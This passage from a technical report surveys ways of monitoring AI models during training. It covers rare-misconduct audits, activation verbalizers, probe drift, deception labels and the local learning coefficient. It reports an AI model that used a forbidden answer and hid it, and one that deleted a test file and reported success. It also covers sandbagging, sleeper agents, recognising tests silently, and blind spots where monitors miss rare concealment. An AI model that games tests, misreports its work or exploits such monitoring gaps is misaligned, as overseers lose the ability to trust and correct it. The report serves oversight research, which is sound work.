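Preparation helps less with rare behaviour. Monitoring of internal use found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At a rate of one in a million, 10,000 ordinary sessions have a 1% chance of including a case, and reaching a 95% chance would take 3 million. Automated audits are meant to improve these odds by constructing situations likely to elicit the behaviour, but Anthropic's audit had trouble simulating the long sessions in which the incidents occurred.

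Long sessions are hard to fit into a short deadline. If a session lasts eight hours and the team needs another eight to read the transcripts and write up the results, a 24-hour gate leaves no time to follow up a surprising result with a second round of tests. Replaying a week of requests in parallel partly solves this, because the tests then take much less than a week. However, staff presumably wrote those requests for older models, and people tend to give a more capable model harder jobs and more freedom.

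Restricting access to a small group limits the harm the model can do during the test, but it also exposes the model to a narrower range of situations than hundreds of employees would create. Testing for more days with the same group would only partly solve this.

Interpretability helped Anthropic understand incidents it already knew about. In one case, an early version of the model came across an answer it had been told not to look up, used it, and made its reported result look less exact. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active during the cover-up. This doesn't show that Anthropic could have used the same features to find the transcript among millions of others.

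A clean result after 24 hours is therefore good evidence against common, obvious misconduct but only weak evidence against rare misconduct. Anthropic still considers the exercise worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside real coding tools.

### Describing activations in words

Alongside the dictionary, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a copy of an earlier version of Mythos Preview that it trained to take the activations at one token as input and write a short description of what they represent. An analyst can read the descriptions directly and doesn't have to name the concepts in advance.

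In one training episode, the verbalizer detected thoughts about grading that the dictionary missed. The model was told to fix some failing tests without modifying any test files. It deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and didn't mention this when it reported success. Nothing it wrote referred to grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions for about 10% of the tokens concerned a grader, including a worry about being penalised for the deletion. The dictionary had an active feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for thinking about graders, and Anthropic suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned one. Anthropic did not test whether these hidden thoughts affected what the model did.

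Anthropic also used the verbalizer to look for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. It found such signs in about 29% of the conversations in its main behavioural audit. As a control, it examined about 2,700 of the model's turns in ordinary internal coding sessions and found only seven cases, or 0.3%. The low rate suggests that the verbalizer wasn't flagging conversations indiscriminately, although false positives could be more common in high-stakes conversations. A probe for the same property was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

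A verbalizer's descriptions can include made-up details, so Anthropic gives weight to a concept only if it keeps appearing, especially across several tokens. A single alarming sentence is therefore a poor reason to halt training.

Verbalizing is also slow, because it generates a separate text for every activation. If each description is 50 tokens long, describing a whole transcript means decoding 50 times as many tokens as the transcript contains. For the audits, Anthropic read only the activation at the colon that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. This greatly reduces the work but could miss a thought that arises halfway through a turn.

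Like a probe or a dictionary, a verbalizer fits only the model it was built for, because the same activations can mean something different in another model or at a later checkpoint. Refitting a verbalizer takes more work than refitting a probe or a dictionary, because it means training a full-sized language model again. Anthropic did not publish the cost of this training or how well a verbalizer built for one checkpoint works on a later one.

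### Long transcripts and lighter checks

Another problem for analysts who use a dictionary on long transcripts is the number of active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from June, notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of them concern grammar or particular words. If 100 features are active on each token, a turn of 1,000 tokens gives an analyst 100,000 activations to interpret.

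Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme averaged the activations over a whole turn and fitted a dictionary to the averages. With this method, the same turn has about 100 active features. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged one were about wrong answers to number puzzles.

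A comparison of averaged and ordinary features used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. The judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging gives a better summary but loses detail. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of its strength to the average, so averaging could hide a brief moment of concealment. The averaged dictionary would therefore be useful when people read and judge a transcript, while the maximum remains better for flagging transcripts.

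Anthropic kept the scan for its next models, using much the same procedure on Claude Opus 4.7. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, again has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations. Anthropic also reported preliminary evidence that Opus 4.8 considered graders without saying so. The card for Claude Opus 5, from July, puts the analyses of the model's internals in one section of about five pages. It has no separate heading for large-scale monitoring, though that alone doesn't mean the company stopped the scan.

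Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5, from June, a lighter check because it was less capable than the company's best models. Anthropic reviewed several tens of thousands of training transcripts, compared with several hundred thousand for Mythos Preview. To measure awareness of being tested, it applied three directions derived from contrasting prompts to a sample of 300 tokens from each transcript. It also asked the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a test.

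Like other probes, these directions are quick to derive and apply. Sampling 300 tokens is reasonable for a property that lasts through a whole conversation, but much less suitable for a passing thought. A ten-token passage in a 30,000-token transcript has only about a 10% chance of having any token sampled.

The two measures also disagreed. The model's own ratings distinguished, to some extent, between real coding sessions and test scenarios based on them, but the probes did not. For invented scenarios in a working coding environment, the ratings did not distinguish tests from real use. A developer who relied on only one measure could have misjudged which tests seemed realistic to the model.

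Anthropic released Sonnet 5 despite a warning during training. It says that the second half of the run was flagged as unhealthy, and that this might partly explain the model's results on a test of factual knowledge.

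## How quickly probes go out of date as training continues

The directions Anthropic used in its lighter check of Claude Sonnet 5, like other probes, may stop working as training continues. Published estimates of how long a frozen probe stays useful range from less than 1,500 steps to most of a pre-training run.

### What a refit costs

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. To measure whether a model treats a statement as true, they took 1,600 statements, half true and half false, covering cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish translations and general facts.

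The model reads each statement, and $x_i$ is the list of activations at its last token. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. After rescaling the activations so that large entries don't dominate, the researchers fit a logistic regression, which chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad p_i=\sigma(w\cdot x_i+b)$$

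The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalizes large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. The fit needs this penalty because a layer of a large model has more activations per token than there are statements. Kimi K2 has 7,168 activations per token, so some $w$ perfectly fits almost any labelling of 1,600 statements, even a random one.

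For the same reason, a probe's score on its own training statements means little. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, the probes scored 1.000 on the statements used to fit them. When Nutter and colleagues fitted the probes on three subjects and tested them on the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.969.

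Refitting such a probe on Kimi K2 requires many passes through the statements. With $n$ statements and $d$ activations per token, each pass takes about $4dn$ operations, half to compute the scores and half to correct the weights. That is 46 million operations per pass, or 92 billion for 2,000 passes, the maximum Nutter and colleagues allowed. Kimi K2 uses 64 billion operations to process one token, so fitting the probe takes about as much computation as processing one and a half tokens.

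Running the checkpoint on the statements takes longer, but still very little time. At 20 tokens each, the statements total 32,000 tokens, which one of Goodfire's eight-GPU nodes would process in just over two seconds. Copying the checkpoint's two terabytes of weights to that node at 10 gigabytes per second would take more than three minutes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) likewise reports that downloading weights took most of the time when probing a long series of public checkpoints.

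A check that pauses training for five minutes every five days takes up 0.07% of the calendar time. Longer texts take longer to process, but not by enough to matter. If the examples were 1,600 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, one node could process them in 38 minutes.

### Frozen probes on later checkpoints

Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an open model with 7 billion weights, Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Their prompts listed pairs of words, added distracting text and then asked for the partner of one word. The probe had to identify the partner from the activations at the end of the question.

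At the start, the probe chose the right word 86.4% of the time. By the end, the frozen probe's accuracy had fallen to 71.4%, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint reached 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss. The model's own accuracy on lists of ten pairs also fell during this training, from 59% to 51%.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes went out of date much faster. Their performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all six cases tested. The models Dingeto trained appear to have been small, with at most 160 million weights.

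In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) found that probes barely went out of date over a far longer stretch of training. Their probes use the model's activations on a test question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. For Apertus-8B, a probe fitted at step 400,000 had an AUROC of 0.781 at that checkpoint and 0.743 at the final one, more than 2.2 million steps later. A probe fitted to the final checkpoint reached 0.786, about 0.04 higher than the old probe. For OLMo 3 7B, the AUROC of a probe fitted at step 200,000 fell from 0.764 to 0.751.

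Each of these probes is a small transformer that reads the activations of many layers. Linear probes averaged only 0.58 on the same task. The transformer probes are still fast. For OLMo 3 7B, checking one checkpoint took about three minutes, compared with about 47 minutes for having the model write out its answers.

Probes also work well when researchers move them from a base model to a model trained from it. Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each base model had two successors, one trained on 800,000 samples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and one trained by its developer as a chat assistant. On requests similar to those used for fitting, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

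Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions. The probes had to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock measured them by $d'$, the distance between the average scores of the two classes in units of their spread, which is related to the AUROC by

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

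where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Probes that read activations within the text lost at most 0.15 on average when Laubrock moved them between versions. Probes that read the final position, where the model forms its answer, lost between 0.7 and 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts at $d'=2$, a loss of 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76.

| Work | Weights | Training in between | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
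|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | 7 billion | 2,400 steps of RL on code | accuracy 0.864 → 0.714 | 0.792 |
| Dingeto | apparently up to 160 million | 1,500 steps | near chance | accuracy restored by realignment |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | 2.2 million steps of pre-training | AUROC 0.781 → 0.743 | 0.786 |
| Tsatsos | 7 to 32 billion | distillation or chat training | AUROC changes by −0.011 to +0.027 | slightly higher than on the base model |
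| Laubrock | 4 to 12 billion | all of post-training | $d'$ up to 0.15 lower in the text, 0.7 to 1.9 lower at the answer | baseline for the comparison |

### Why the estimates differ

Where a probe takes its activations from in the text explains part of the spread. The activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Post-training changes how a model responds much more than how it processes its input, so it makes sense that activations change most where the answer begins. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe used activations from the end of a question and became noticeably out of date. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the request itself, with no question or chat formatting after it, and found almost no loss in performance.

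Laubrock's test was somewhat lenient because it rescaled the activations separately for each version of the model. A completely frozen probe might do worse. Many of the probes on longer texts also scored so close to the maximum that they could hardly show a loss. The short chat messages left more room for a loss to show, but even there the largest loss within the text was 0.16.

How quickly a probe goes out of date also depends on the task. Harmful requests and machine-written texts differ from other texts in their vocabulary, which a model has to keep representing as it trains. In Laubrock's experiment, classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes. Tsatsos found that a classifier that saw only the text did worse than the probes, reaching 0.73 on the original kind of request compared with their 0.88 to 0.93. A probe for the partner of an arbitrary word has no such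 surface cue and has to rely on how the model links the two words.

Liu and colleagues' probes may last so long because they mostly measure how hard a question is, and hard questions tend to stay hard throughout a run. One of their experiments suggests this. When they added random noise to OLMo 3's weights, its actual success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the frozen probe's forecast fell only from 52% to 46%, less than a third of the actual decline. The probe still ranked the questions about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.76.

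A deception probe might well go out of date faster than these broad probes. A model that deceives carefully would avoid suspicious wording, and the probe would often have to read the model's reply, where Laubrock found the largest changes. No study here directly measured how quickly a deception probe goes out of date.

Step counts are a poor measure of training because steps vary in size and change a model more at some stages than at others. Among Tsatsos's models, distillation lowered the cosine similarity between a model's activations and the base model's to between 0.79 and 0.96. Some models that had received only reinforcement learning stayed at 0.9998 or above, and Tsatsos left them out because a probe would obviously survive so small a change. The model that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied had also received only reinforcement learning, but its probe did go out of date, so a developer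 can't assume that this kind of training is harmless to probes.

Dingeto's models were small, but Dingeto cites E. Duan's *Do activation monitors survive model updates?* (2026) for the same kind of drift in models with 2 and 7 billion weights. This suggests that small model size doesn't fully explain the drift.

### Rotated or lost

When a frozen probe fails, the model may still represent the property, but in a different direction. If the direction that separates two classes turns by an angle $\theta$, and the classes are equally spread in every direction, the old probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$.

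If the direction a probe measures turns by 30°, the probe keeps 87% of its separation between classes, which is the cosine of the angle. A probe that started with an AUROC of 0.92 would fall only to 0.89. In Tsatsos's distilled models, the direction turned by 30° to 35° and the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation. This is more than the cosine predicts, probably because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probes' output. A fall to near chance would require a turn of almost 90° or some other distortion.

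A developer can often repair a probe without any labels. The developer runs the old and new checkpoints on the same ordinary text, records both sets of activations, and finds the matrix $A$ and offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum\lVert A\,x_{\text{new}}+c-x_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

This is an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations gives

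$$w\cdot(A\,x_{\text{new}}+c)+b=(A^{\top}w)\cdot x_{\text{new}}+(w\cdot c+b)$$

so the repaired probe is just another linear probe with new weights and a new offset.

Dingeto found that such a map restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone undid about half of the drift. Undoing the rest required stretching or skewing the activations along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

The repair would also take little computation at the scale of Kimi K2. One node could process a million tokens in 71 seconds, and fitting the map would take less than 1% as much computation. The developer would have to store 14 gigabytes of old activations for each layer.

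However, as with dictionaries, the average error can be low even when the fit is bad for a rarely active direction, such as one related to deception. Including transcripts from tests that tempt the model to deceive in the data used for the fit would help, and nobody would have to label them.

No map can recover information that the model has stopped representing. Dingeto caused this by adding a training objective that pulled a model's activations towards a simplified reconstruction of them. Newly fitted probes also failed, so the information had gone. The model still predicted text equally well, so the problem could not be detected from the loss.

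Most cases are less clear. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, even the refitted probe lost seven percentage points. That could mean the model kept less of the information, or that it stored it in a form that is harder to read with a linear probe. They say their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Another refitted probe on the same run showed no clear trend. In Laubrock's study, the refitted probes at the answer position got worse on at least one kind of text in four of the six model families, so post-training seems to have both moved and weakened the information there.

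A probe's accuracy can also fall because training has changed what the model treats as true. Nutter and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B on invented documents to give them hidden behaviours. As a side effect, the average probability the copies gave to an unrelated made-up name being real rose from about 6% to about 60%.

After this training, a frozen truth probe's AUROC at separating real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65. Part of that drop may reflect a real change in the model, which no longer distinguished the two as sharply. But the probe's scores mainly fell for real things and barely rose for fictional ones. That doesn't match the model's answers, so the probe had probably gone out of date as well.

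### Thresholds go out of date separately

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. A halt trigger also needs a threshold, and the probe's scores can shift even if their order hardly changes.

Tsatsos tested the probes on requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. At the default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of these requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. The AUROC of the transferred probes changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 on the same test set, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the rise in false alarms.

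Thresholds can fail on new text even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in the original test set, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in a different collection.

If nearly all ordinary transcripts are honest, the developer can easily reset the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold from a fresh calibration sample. But measuring how many deceptive transcripts the new threshold catches requires examples of deception.

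### The supply of labels for deception

Labels for a truth probe can be reused at every checkpoint, because whether a statement about a city is true doesn't depend on the model. Liu and colleagues had to generate new labels for each checkpoint they fitted a probe to, because theirs depended on the model's own answers, but a program could do this. For OLMo 3 7B, they sampled eight answers to each of about 29,500 questions and compared them with the known solutions.

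Deception has no such answer key, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. To label a statement as deception, a researcher needs evidence that this particular checkpoint represented the truth and said something else in order to mislead. A checkpoint can read another model's lies in seconds, but these are only a partial substitute, because its activations when reading a lie may differ from those when telling one.

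Natural examples of deception are too rare to collect. At the rate of clear cover-ups that Anthropic found in Claude Code, finding 100 examples would require more than 100 million transcripts. Researchers therefore instruct models to lie, put them in situations that reward lying, or train copies to deceive. Someone still has to check and label the transcripts. At ten minutes each, 1,600 transcripts would take 267 hours to label, compared with a few minutes to refit the probe.

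Probes trained on staged lies can work well on more realistic deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B using simple examples of instructed dishonesty and role-play, then tested them on cases such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly in a safety test. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

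*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) reports similar results. Its probe directions carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents came from the same base model, but not between base models. This is mildly encouraging for reusing probes within one run, and suggests that a new pre-training run needs new probes. But these models were deliberately trained to have their hidden behaviour, which may leave a clearer signal than deception that arises on its own.

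Lie detectors do less well on broader tests. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detectors, including some that read activations, consistently missed certain kinds of lie. They did worst when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied, which is when a developer would most want evidence from inside the model.

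Laubrock's authorship probes, when fitted on newspaper articles, ranked short chats the wrong way round in the Gemma and Qwen models, with a $d'$ of around −0.5. Changing the text type harmed the probes' performance far more than post-training had when the text type stayed the same. If deception probes behave similarly, a new form of deception could defeat even a recently refitted probe.

Nutter and colleagues' main technique might make labels cheaper. They train a small change to the weights, $\Delta$, on the base model and add it to a later checkpoint:

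$$\theta_{\text{grafted}}=\theta_{\text{later}}+\Delta$$

The researchers used this to install hidden behaviours, and the same $\Delta$ worked after each stage of OLMo 3's post-training. A developer could therefore prepare one change that makes a model deceive, add it to every checkpoint, and collect new examples without training a deceptive copy each time. But grafts sometimes produce the intended behaviour only weakly. On Llama 3.3 70B, the average score for showing that behaviour was 42.5 out of 100 with a graft, 74.6 with direct training of the finished model, and 27.2 for the unaltered model. As with sleeper agents, installed deception may also look different inside the model from deception that arises during training.

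Developers need labelled examples to test even a repaired probe. If it catches 45 of 50 known cases of deception at the new checkpoint, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, and the result applies only to the kinds of deception in the sample. As with Anthropic's feature scan, training a model against the probe can also change what the probe measures.

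## Detecting that a model is changing: the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is a candidate for a measure that might show a developer when a model has changed enough to deserve a closer look. It would not require labelled examples of deception, as a deception probe does, or somebody to name features, as a new feature dictionary does. It comes from developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an alternative to measures that researchers have to design for one particular ability.

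### What the coefficient measures

A model's loss is its average prediction error. Around any checkpoint, some small changes to the weights raise the loss. Others leave it the same, because the model doesn't use those weights or because a change in one can cancel a change in another. The more of these harmless changes there are, the lower the local learning coefficient.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of weight settings near the checkpoint $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

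$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. When $m$ is 1, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. For a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, so the volume halves. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, so the volume shrinks by 16%.

If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, a weight adds 1/2 to the local learning coefficient when the loss rises with its square, 1/4 when the loss rises with its fourth power, and nothing when the model doesn't use it. The coefficient is therefore a little like half the number of weights that matter. Lau and colleagues estimated it at about 1,000 for an image classifier with 1.9 million weights.

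Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind the coefficient, gives a reason to expect sudden changes. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it on $n$ examples. The learner favours the region with the lowest value of

$$F_n \approx nL+\lambda\log n$$

where $L$ is the lowest loss in that region. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another but a coefficient 100 higher. The simpler solution wins until $n/\log n$ reaches 100,000, at about 1.4 million examples. Beyond that point the learner's belief moves quickly to the more complex one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, and nobody has worked out exactly how the two are related, so the prediction has to stand or fall by experiment.

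### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient as

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss averaged over $n$ samples, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, is usually $1/\log n$. The expectation runs over weights near the checkpoint, drawn with probability proportional to

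$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term favours low loss, and the second keeps the weights close to $w^*$. If the loss rises along some direction as $a|w|^k$ and $\gamma$ is small, the average rise is $1/(k\,n\beta)$, and the direction therefore adds $1/k$ to the estimate. The constant $a$ cancels out, so steep and shallow valleys with the same $k$ add the same amount.

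Drawing the weights takes an algorithm called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is close to ordinary training:

1. Start a chain at the checkpoint's weights.
2. Draw a batch of text, and compute its loss and the gradient.
3. Move the weights slightly downhill, and slightly back towards $w^*$.
4. Add a small random number to every weight.
5. Record the loss and repeat.
6. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising. Average the rest, subtract the loss at $w^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

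With step size $s$, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{s}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\right]+\mathcal{N}(0,s)$$

Analysts usually run several chains and average their estimates. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same batches and random numbers at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother.

### What one estimate costs

Suppose an analyst runs 4 chains of 2,000 steps, which makes 8,000 gradient steps per checkpoint. Each needs a forward and a backward pass, as a training step does. If the developer takes $S$ training steps between two checks, with $B$ tokens per batch, and the sampler uses batches of $b$ tokens, the estimate takes

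$$\frac{8{,}000\,b}{S\,B}$$

of the computation spent on training between the checks.

A 60-day run on Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, in batches of 50 million tokens, would complete about 25,800 steps every five days. The times below assume Goodfire's 80 GPUs and three times as much computation per token as its harvest.

| Sampler's batch | Tokens per estimate | Share of five days' training computation | Time on 80 GPUs |
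|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million tokens, as in training | 400 billion | 31% | 99 days |
| 500,000 tokens | 4 billion | 0.31% | 24 hours |
| 100,000 tokens | 0.8 billion | 0.06% | 5 hours |

Equally large batches are not feasible. Smaller ones seem acceptable, since Hoogland and colleagues found that batch size had a negligible effect on their estimates over the range they tried, though they tested this on a tiny model. Memory is also a constraint, because a chain has to hold the current weights, the original weights and a gradient, which takes about six terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K2.

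The chains may also have to be much longer. Lau and colleagues used 10,000 steps for their smallest networks and 50,000 for those with a million weights or more, because larger networks needed a smaller step size. At 500,000 tokens per batch, 50,000 steps would take more than six days on the same GPUs, so the next checkpoint would arrive before the estimate for the previous one was finished.

Tracking the coefficient over a whole run takes even more compute. Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights in 6 GPU-hours, then spent about 200 GPU-hours estimating its coefficient across the run, with 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. In repeat runs with fewer chains, the estimates took about 2 TPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for training.

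### Stages in small models

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, whose many layers are together equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. Mathematicians have derived the true coefficients for these networks, so the estimates can be checked. The estimates closely matched the true values for networks of about 1,000 to 100 million weights. This is good evidence that the method works, but Kimi K2 has 10,000 times as many weights as the largest of these networks, and nobody knows the true value for a transformer, the kind of network used in language models.

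Evidence suggests that in transformers the coefficient changes when the model changes in a recognisable way. Hoogland and colleagues divided their language model's training into stages, with a boundary wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | What the model learned | Same point in a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow the current one | until day 1 |
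| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens | until day 8 |
| 6,500–8,500 | first part of the induction circuit | until day 10 |
| 8,500–17,000 | rest of the induction circuit | until day 20 |
| 17,000–50,000 | nothing significant found | until day 60 |

The induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, once the name "Dursley" has appeared, the model can complete it after seeing only the "D". The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

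The first four stages reappeared in all five training runs from different random starting points. The boundaries between stages were not clearly visible in the loss, so the coefficient gave information an engineer would not otherwise have had. But the stage from step 6,500 to step 8,500 corresponds to only 2.4 days of a 60-day run, so checks every five days could miss it.

The second experiment, on a transformer with about 50,000 weights, is closer to a safety problem. The model had to work out a linear rule from a few examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 it kept improving on ordinary inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The coefficient fell over the same period. Many weights in the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, were shrinking towards zero, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall. Standard measures of the loss surface's curvature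 missed three of the four stage boundaries.

### A test on reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the average reward the agent gets.

Their agent is a simulated mouse in an 11-by-11 grid that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In some episodes the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. In a typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese.

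The coefficient jumped each time the regret dropped. Over 25 runs, it averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. It varied a lot between runs in the second and third phases, with standard deviations of 47 and 85, so a fixed threshold taken from one run might not suit another.

The last jump marked an improvement. During the second phase the mouse pursued the wrong goal, though its behaviour looked right whenever the cheese was in the corner. A halt trigger that fired on the jump would have stopped the run just as the mouse began to do what its designers wanted. The coefficient also drifted down during the third phase, even though the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

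Applying the method to a language model in RL would raise a further difficulty. Every step of a chain changes the weights, and the regret of the changed model depends on what that model would do. Generating new transcripts at each step would be slow. The theory of Elliott and colleagues allows an analyst to reuse old transcripts if each one gets the weight

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_w(a_t\mid o_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_{t-1})}$$

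which compares how likely the changed and the old model are to take the recorded actions $a_t$ after the observations $o_{t-1}$. For a language model, each token counts as an action. If the ratio for each token typically differs from 1 by 1%, independently of the others, the weight of a 20,000-token transcript is typically off by a factor of four. A few transcripts would then dominate the average.

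### Finding which part of the model changed

A single local learning coefficient for the whole model shows when something changed but not what. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to interpret a change after detecting it. They also expect only large changes to show up in the curve.

One response is to measure parts of the model separately. To estimate a refined coefficient, researchers keep most of the weights fixed and sample only those of one component, such as an attention head. According to Elliott and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues used refined coefficients to detect attention heads taking on different roles during training. The computation required rises with the number of components. Separate estimates for Kimi K2's 61 layers, at 500,000 tokens per batch, could take 19% of the training computation between checks.

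Another response also asks which text the component matters for. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, imagine mixing a small share $h$ of some other text, such as legal documents, into the training data. Let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in loss when only the weights of component $C$ move. The susceptibility of the component to that text is

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\langle\phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\;L_{\text{other}}-L\right)$$

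where the angle brackets denote an average over the sampled weights, and $L_{\text{other}}$ is the loss on the other text. Because of the second form, the analyst doesn't have to retrain the model on the new mixture. The sampled weights and their losses on both kinds of text are enough.

Baker and colleagues also calculate the susceptibility for single tokens. After subtracting the component's average, they interpret a negative value as a sign that the component helps predict the token and a positive value as a sign that the component suppresses it. In a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, they could use this method to separate the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between heads are slight, and detecting them probably requires accurate sampling.

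*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses a larger model, a Pythia with 14 million weights. It groups 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities and finds hundreds of patterns, including words that open a sentence and pieces of mathematical notation. The tokens don't need to be labelled first, but someone has to recognise what the tokens in each group have in common. A developer could in principle compare the groups at two checkpoints, or calculate susceptibilities to honeypot transcripts. Neither Baker and colleagues nor *Towards Spectroscopy* tests whether these approaches detect deception.

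### Sampler settings and unfinished training

The estimate depends on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from the checkpoint and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the numbers can grow until the calculation fails. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varies sixfold and the chain length fivefold between experiments.

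Lau and colleagues recommend choosing the settings using diagnostics, such as checking that the loss along a chain has levelled off. They then compare estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings. This is reasonable for finished experiments, but during a run, settings that suit one checkpoint may fail at another, as Hoogland and colleagues found. Lau and colleagues removed the rare failed estimates by hand, but an analyst working mid-run would have to decide whether a strange value came from a failed chain or a change in the model.

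Constant settings don't remove the problem entirely. The true coefficient ignores how steeply the loss rises, but the pull towards $w^*$ makes the estimate depend on it. For a direction in which the loss rises as $\tfrac12 hw^2$, the contribution is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues used $\gamma=100$ and $n\beta\approx 22$ for their language model. With these values, a tenfold increase in $h$ from 4.6 to 46 raises the contribution from 0.25 to 0.45, although the true coefficient stays the same.

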